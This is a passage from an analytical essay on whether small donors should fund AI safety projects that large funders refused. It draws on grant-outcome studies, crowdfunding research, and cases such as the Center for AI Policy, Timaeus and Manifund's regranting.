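The most careful study of rejected applicants, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), used records of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and reviewers' scores largely decided who got one. The study compared 623 junior scientists who had just missed the cutoff with 561 who had just cleared it. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable beforehand on all ten characteristics checked, including past publications and citations.

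Among applicants who stayed in the NIH system, near misses and near winners published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers. A near miss also raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points.

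Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better because the weaker scientists among them had given up. They removed near winners with many papers and few hits until both groups had shrunk equally, and the near misses still did better. They also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a cutoff while allowing for their scores, and again found an advantage for the near misses. They think the setback itself may have taught people something or made them try harder.

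Just missing the cutoff did not predict worse work later, which fits Linch's view that many close decisions are between projects of nearly equal value. But Wang and colleagues could not establish how far their findings extend beyond near misses, and a small donor usually can't tell whether a project missed the LTFF's threshold by 0.1 or by 4. They also tracked people's careers rather than the refused proposals, some of which may have deserved rejection. And if the setback itself improved these scientists, a donor who replaced the grant might have undone the benefit. The better argument for stepping in is that some scientists left after narrowly missing a grant.

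Crowdfunding looks more like the small donor's situation, because many people with little information choose among firms that may have failed to raise money elsewhere. *Equity Crowdfunding, Shareholder Structures, and Firm Performance*, by Walthoff-Borm, Vanacker and Collewaert, compares 205 British firms that sold shares to the public through two websites between 2012 and 2015 with firms that raised capital some other way. The firms in each pair raised money in the same year and were similar in industry, size, age, profitability and intangible assets. By December 2017, 17% of the crowdfunded firms had failed, compared with 2% of the others. But 17 of the crowdfunded firms had applied for patents, compared with 5 of the others.

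Walthoff-Borm and colleagues interpret the failures as a sign of adverse selection, though they note that matching can't fully separate the effects of crowdfunding from the kind of firm that seeks it. Applying the result to grants is a bigger problem, because the study doesn't compare firms that experts chose with firms that experts refused. Only 1% of the comparison firms had raised venture capital, and the kind of money the others raised mostly comes from owners, their families and their friends. The study may show only that firms are less likely to fail when their founders have savings or wealthy relatives.

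A German study by Blaseg, Cumming and Koetter (2021), *Equity crowdfunding*, looked more directly at why firms turn to the public. It examined whether a firm's bank was in distress, meaning it had needed state support. Esade's *Equity crowdfunding*, a summary from the business school where Blaseg works, describes a comparison of 163 crowdfunded ventures with 163 similar ones. Firms tied to distressed banks were 9% more likely to use crowdfunding, and those that did were up to 12% more likely to fail.

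These firms failed more often, although the trouble was at the funder's end, as it was for the groups that Good Ventures dropped. Blaseg and colleagues suggest that riskier banks tend to have weaker firms as customers to begin with. Similarly, if a careless funder runs out of money, its former grantees may be weaker on average than a careful funder's, even though none of them lost their funding through any fault of their own.

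Mollick and Nanda (2016) compared the public's choices of theatre projects with those of experts, and Walthoff-Borm and colleagues report that the two largely agreed. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in quality between the projects that only the public had chosen and those that both had chosen, so in that setting an expert's refusal was not a sign of a worse project. This is less likely to hold for AI safety grants, because a funder's advantage often comes from what it has heard about the applicant, which isn't in the pitch.

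### One success in a hundred

Austin Chen argued, in the exchange with Jeff Kaufman under Linch's post, that even if most refused projects are bad, one enormous success among them might outweigh the rest. But the totals for Chen's two imaginary sets, +600 and −1,000, are for all 100 projects, and a small donor who comes after a large funder can choose only from those the funder refused. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the funder has a 70% chance of picking each big success and a 10% chance of picking each harmful project. In the first set (one project at +1,000 and four at −100), the funder's picks have an expected value of 700 − 40 = +660. The refused projects have an expected value of 300 − 360 = −60, so funding all of them would do slight harm on average, although the full set was worth +600. In the second set (two at +1,000 and three at −1,000), the refused projects have an expected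 value of 600 − 2,700 = −2,100.

The answer for the first set changes if funders are bad at spotting big successes. If the funder has only a 10% chance of picking the project worth +1,000, the refused projects are worth 900 − 360 = +540 on average. They break even when the funder has a 36% chance of missing it. Chen suspects that funders miss a lot, because the best projects often don't look that good at the start. One example is Manifold, a prediction market company that Chen helped to found. It looked "pretty sketchy" at the time, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and others turned it down, but Alexander's grants programme funded it. Manifold is a fair example of a funder taking a chance on something others had refused, but it survived, and founders are less likely to bring up refused projects that came to nothing.

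Kaufman's reply about harmful grants also mentioned people with poor judgement about information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous if it spreads. In the same arithmetic, such harm makes the refused projects worth −60. They would be worth +300 to an investor, who can lose only the stake and would count the four harmful projects in the first set as roughly zero. Chen accepted that the risk was real but doubted that it should weigh heavily, since extra screening also puts off good applicants. Chen also doubted the start-up comparison, because a grant's impact is much harder to measure than a company's results.

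Among British firms still reporting accounts, the best quarter of the crowdfunded ones made notably higher profits than the best quarter of the others, and the worst quarter made far larger losses. The crowdfunded firms thus had a wider spread of results, as Chen would expect. But the larger losses fell on the firms and their investors, and Kaufman is concerned about harm to everyone else, which company accounts don't record.

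## AI safety projects and independent researchers

The Center for AI Policy, a small US advocacy group, asked the public for money in 2025 after several major funders had declined to support it. Its staff wanted Congress to set up a licensing system for advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors. They had met congressional staffers more than 400 times in two years.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the appeal by warning about adverse selection. Nanda didn't know the group well but noted that eight funders had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the LTFF and Manifund. One reason the group had heard was that third parties didn't think it was a valuable opportunity. Nanda thought this could be a very good reason if those people were well informed, and added that critics often want to stay anonymous.

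Nanda gave four conditions for donating anyway, joining some of them with "or":

- The donor is confident that the project can't do much harm. (Nanda doubted this about political advocacy.)
- The donor has a decent idea why the funders declined, and disagrees.
- The donor thinks so little of all those funders that their refusals hardly matter.
- The donor knows enough to judge the project, and the funders don't know much more.

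The first is a guard against the unilateralist's curse. Each of the others describes a donor for whom one of the argument's premises fails.

Nanda also doubted that funders were merely nervous about politics. If they were, Nanda would have expected them to recommend the center privately to less constrained donors, or to say publicly that they had no important objection.

The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, answered that nobody would explain the refusals. Funders had said other opportunities seemed more valuable, but Green-Lowe didn't know their criteria. At least one had tried to estimate how much good the center's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why such an estimate counted against laws that were unlikely to pass but would do far more good than most if they did. Another possible factor was that the co-founder, Thomas Larsen, had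 left in spring 2024, less than a year after the center started. Green-Lowe thought donors should consider this but not treat it as decisive. If a funder had named people the center had offended, or explained why its proposals were unrealistic, Green-Lowe would probably have accepted the judgement.

The center's eight refusals are weaker evidence against it than eight independent refusals on the merits would be. In the earlier example, each independent refusal on the merits divided the odds that a project was good by three, so eight would divide them by 6,561. But at least one of the eight funders was relying on what other people said, so the refusals weren't all independent. Some may also not have been about merit. The LTFF doesn't seem to have funded any group of the center's legal type, a US non-profit that works mainly on advocacy and whose donors get no tax deduction. Longview differs,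 since it reports supporting US policy advocacy in 2025. A ninth funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had backed the center more than once.

The center ran out of money and closed later that year. A former staff member then wrote about why. The writer had at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but several people familiar with the funding said the main problem was the center's own shortcomings, and the writer came to give these more weight. The center had hired too quickly, put people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction, and two of its founding team had left early.

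The writer still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy, and guessed that only about 2.5% of AI safety money went directly to advocacy. Major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, by the writer's count, and preferred projects with quick, concrete results. But the writer knew of no funder that had dismissed the center without at least a shallow evaluation, so funders had refused the project rather than overlooked it.

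The center closed for lack of the money the funders had refused, so its closure doesn't show that they were right. The hiring problems are better evidence. A donor can't learn about such problems from an appeal, but a well-connected funder might hear about them. Nanda's caution was therefore reasonable. It is much harder to say whether another $20,000 would have done any good, since even the former staff member didn't know how much the center had achieved.

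### Timaeus

Manifund's favourite success is Timaeus, a research group that began in 2023 as a six-month project on "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Four Manifund regrantors gave it about $143,000 that August. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, considers this the ideal case for regranting because it uses an expert's private knowledge.

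In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest in AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs.

There is no sign that any large funder had turned Timaeus down. Timaeus said in its 2023 Manifund application that it had no other funding yet and had sent similar requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both approved funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $29,400 for Timaeus through Lightspeed and $426,000 through its own round. No large funder had made a decision when the regrantors gave, so Timaeus supports the case for funding projects that large funders have not yet evaluated,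 but is no evidence about projects they have refused.

The regrantors' money may also have made less difference than it seems. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised the other funding anyway. Hoogland said the grant let the group start months earlier, and the regrantors' public support helped persuade later funders.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates the grant's value by treating Timaeus as a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 the group raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had cost.

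The calculation assumes that donors "buy" the same share of the group every year, so that its value rises in proportion to the money it raises. The 20% is a guess, though Manifund meant it to be conservative. With only the unconditional $108 million included, the return falls to 36-fold and the stake to just under $5.2 million. More fundamentally, a large grant in 2026 shows what Coefficient Giving expects from Resolution, not how much good Timaeus has done.

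Timaeus also shows that an unfilled funding request does not necessarily mean large funders rejected the project. In 2024 it asked for $670,000 on Manifund and received $80,680 (Timaeus, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*). By then it had already raised $800,000 from funders including the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave it $3.5 million.

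Manifund chose Timaeus as an example after Timaeus had succeeded. For its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund (2026) asked an AI model to rank its past grants in retrospect, and presented six of the top eight as "top hits". These six entries add up to about $740,000, a seventh of the programme's total. A fair test would also need the outcomes of the other six sevenths. Manifund doesn't describe any of the six as a project that a large funder had rejected. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when the regrantors funded it.

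### Two projects that Open Philanthropy passed on

Joel Becker, one of Manifund's regrantors in 2023, made two grants that are more relevant to the question. He thought Open Philanthropy had passed on both projects, but added "sort of, it's complicated".

Good Ancestors Policy (GAP) lobbies the Australian government to reduce catastrophic risks. Becker gave it $10,000. Another regrantor, writing on Manifund, added a last $5,000 despite thinking GAP was reasonably likely to shut down anyway. It survived, and Open Philanthropy later recommended $582,000 for it over two years (*Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*). The group, now called Good Ancestors, has since hired two senior people and doesn't want more than half its money to come from one donor.

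ALERT was a plan for a team to respond to emerging global catastrophes. Becker gave it $8,000 in three instalments. It became Sentinel, which has forecasters watching for early signs of disaster and a reserve of people who could act on them. Its founder, Nuño Sempere, reported on Manifund that the forecasting was going very well and the emergency response less well. He was much more confident in Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than in its ability to respond to one. Sentinel has kept going on modest donations and has set out how it could expand its forecasting from about $85,000 a year to $264,000.

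Neither grant looks like a mistake, and in GAP's case the large funder later changed its mind. But these are only two projects, both still small when Becker funded them, and it isn't clear how thoroughly Open Philanthropy had looked at either. They show that a large funder's decision to pass needn't be final, but not how often such decisions are wrong.

### Independent researchers

An independent researcher who wants $25,000 for six months' work is asking for much less than an organisation like the Center for AI Policy would, so a large foundation can't justify spending much staff time on the request. Shulman estimates that Open Philanthropy makes well over $1,000 in grants per hour of staff time. At that rate, a $25,000 grant would justify less than 25 hours, including the paperwork. The researcher may also have no track record, which leaves a funder with little to evaluate.

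Many researchers never apply to large funders. Becker claimed to be the reason three grantees applied for any funding at all. One was Robert Long, who hadn't been turned down by a large funder because he hadn't applied to one. He received $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness and went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

Nanda was wary about the Center for AI Policy, but in an earlier discussion thought it "clearly good" for small donors to fund people without a track record, such as independent researchers or the founders of a small new group, if the donor finds them promising. However, Nanda said that if Open Philanthropy stopped funding an organisation, that would be a fairly strong reason for other donors to stop too, because staff would have studied the group and decided against the easy option of renewing.

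Manifund's best example is Joseph Bloom, who had been doing independent interpretability research for six months when a $25,000 grant in July 2023 paid for six more. Bloom used it to release SAE Lens, a widely used software library for studying what goes on inside AI models, and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Manifund chose this example, too, after the work had succeeded. Lightspeed also recommended $52,000 in 2023 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", apparently by the same Bloom, so again another funder was willing to support the researcher.

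A funder may already have read an individual's application, though. *April 2023* (Bergal, 2023), one of the LTFF's grant reports, gives an average of 90 applications a month in early 2023, up from 35 in late 2021, and many of the fund's grants went to individuals. Someone who had been looking for AI safety funding for a year had probably applied to the fund.

But many of the refusals in that period were due to a lack of money. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Lightspeed received about 600 requests in 2023. One of its evaluators found $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the usual standard, and expected to find more with more time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, so an individual it turned down that year could easily have met that standard.

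Paying individuals is also difficult. Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, accounts from which they can recommend grants, and most of these pay only established charities. A researcher therefore first has to find a charity to receive the money. Manifund now serves as that charity for donors who have at least $50,000 to give and want to choose their own grantees. The difficulty gives many donors a reason unrelated to the research to pass over a good researcher.

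### Finding out why a funder said no

Donors can sometimes find out funders' reasons, most simply by asking. In the same discussion as Nanda's comments on independent researchers, another commenter said that most funders will tell a donor privately whether they declined a project and often why, or at least whether they oppose it or just weren't interested. Even that distinction is very useful, because only opposition is much of a warning. But the commenter was describing donors whom the community knows, and a stranger with $20,000 might not get a reply.

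Donors can also ask applicants which other funders have rejected their project. In a comment on Linch's post, Tristan Williams suggested putting this question on every application form. Another commenter replied that the LTFF already asked about applications to Open Philanthropy, and that lying made little sense in such a small community. Linch wanted a standard list of funders, though it would be hard to decide whose rejections were relevant. Such a list would at least let donors distinguish projects that other funders rejected from those they never saw. It wouldn't give the reasons for rejection, which applicants often don't know themselves, as in Green-Lowe's case.

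*‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, a post about how Manifund could evaluate charities, proposes inviting groups to explain on their fundraising pages why they haven't found money elsewhere. Experts could comment anonymously after Manifund had verified their identities, or choose a ready-made reaction such as "Right idea, wrong team". These would be useful to a small donor, who otherwise has only the group's own pitch.

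Funders could also pool what they know. Scott Alexander suggested a private chat channel where one grantmaker could ask the others about an applicant, and Linch said something similar was being prepared. Austin Chen thought this was worth the trouble for grants above about $50,000. For smaller grants, every check would interrupt somebody and delay the applicant's money. Funders that work in rounds can save time by sending each other a list of 40 names and asking for any red flags.

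One objection is that such channels spread rumours the applicant can't answer. The commenter Yellow argued that if an accusation is too vague or too private to publish, passing it around among funders can be worse than publishing it. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. Dawn Drescher gave the example of a rumour that someone is a drug addict, which a long-term flatmate could correct if it were public.

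A funder acted on what third parties had said about the Center for AI Policy, and Green-Lowe couldn't reply without knowing what they had said. The third parties may well have been right, but if they were wrong, the same remark could have cost the center several grants. Chen's alternative was a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read. Chen would have been happy to share Manifund's views there 97% of the time, but the other 3% probably includes the worst accusations.

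### When it is worth checking

*Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced an AI tool for evaluating grant proposals. In the comments in June 2025, Trevor Levin asked how the tool would deal with adverse selection. Chen said that a user could have it search for warning signs, such as Open Philanthropy declining to fund a group it had funded two years earlier.

But Chen also thought that the money and impact lost to adverse selection were "pretty negligible" compared with what there was to gain from growing the field. The bigger problems were a shortage of great projects, a shortage of donors ready to give, and the long wait to find out whether a grant had worked. Chen wasn't very confident of this. Levin agreed that adverse selection was a smaller problem than those, but thought it deserved some attention because donors could do something about it. Levin would worry more in three cases:

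- The gift is large. Paying one person for a project can rarely do much harm, whereas enabling them to run an organisation is another matter. Small requests are also more likely to have escaped the large funders' notice.
- The person or organisation has been around for a while.
- The project is risky.

Levin advised donors to check with professional grantmakers in these cases, and especially for gifts of $100,000 or more. By then, Open Philanthropy had set up an advisory service for donors.

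Neither Chen nor Levin had figures for the losses, but both may be right, since Chen was talking about the field as a whole and Levin about a donor with a particular decision to make. A few wasted grants hardly matter to a field that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but one matters a great deal to a donor who put a whole year's giving into it, and asking takes only an email. The Center for AI Policy was two years old and worked in politics, so a donor had good reason to ask, whereas Bloom's request had none of Levin's three signs.

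Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommends avoiding adverse selection by giving where you have local knowledge. If you know that others haven't funded someone because they have never heard of that person, he writes, "That's a great trade." Hubinger was in this position with Hoogland. But people tend to think well of their friends, so a donor's local knowledge needs to include more than liking the person.

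Mowshowitz also warns against funding only what would otherwise collapse. Doing so gives charities an incentive to put their best work at risk and punishes those that run on little money. A donor who follows this advice will sometimes give to groups that large funders also support, where adverse selection is much less of a worry.

Mowshowitz evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and did not have time to investigate every promising one seriously. In 2025 the fund also received more high-quality applications than it could support. A rejection from the fund is therefore weaker evidence against a project than it might seem.

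### New money in 2026

Funders expect much more money soon. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are getting chances to sell their shares in the companies. Resolution expects an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, and is preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

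This will change which projects are left for small donors. In the earlier example, once the funder can afford every project it likes instead of half, the share of unfunded projects that are good falls from 22.7% to 12.5%. A second funder that judged the rest independently would lower that share further.

But money also attracts new projects. Suppose the first funder has refused 72 projects, 9 of them good, and 100 new ones then appear, of which 30 are good, as in the original 100. If nobody has time to read the new ones, 39 of the 172 unfunded projects are good, which is 22.7% again. A refused project is a worse prospect than it was when money was short, but a new project that nobody has read is not.

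Funders may not be able to keep up with the new projects. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and it decided on Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. But it is also making bigger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and working on those may leave it little time for an applicant who needs $25,000.

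Manifund expects good opportunities to be scarcer than money, and wants more part-time grantmakers to look for new ones. It says many of its best regrantors have been AI company employees, who knew the field but until now had little money of their own to give. The donor with $20,000 competes with these well-informed employees. They may know an unknown researcher from work and fund the person before any public appeal, and they may have heard why a colleague's project isn't worth funding.
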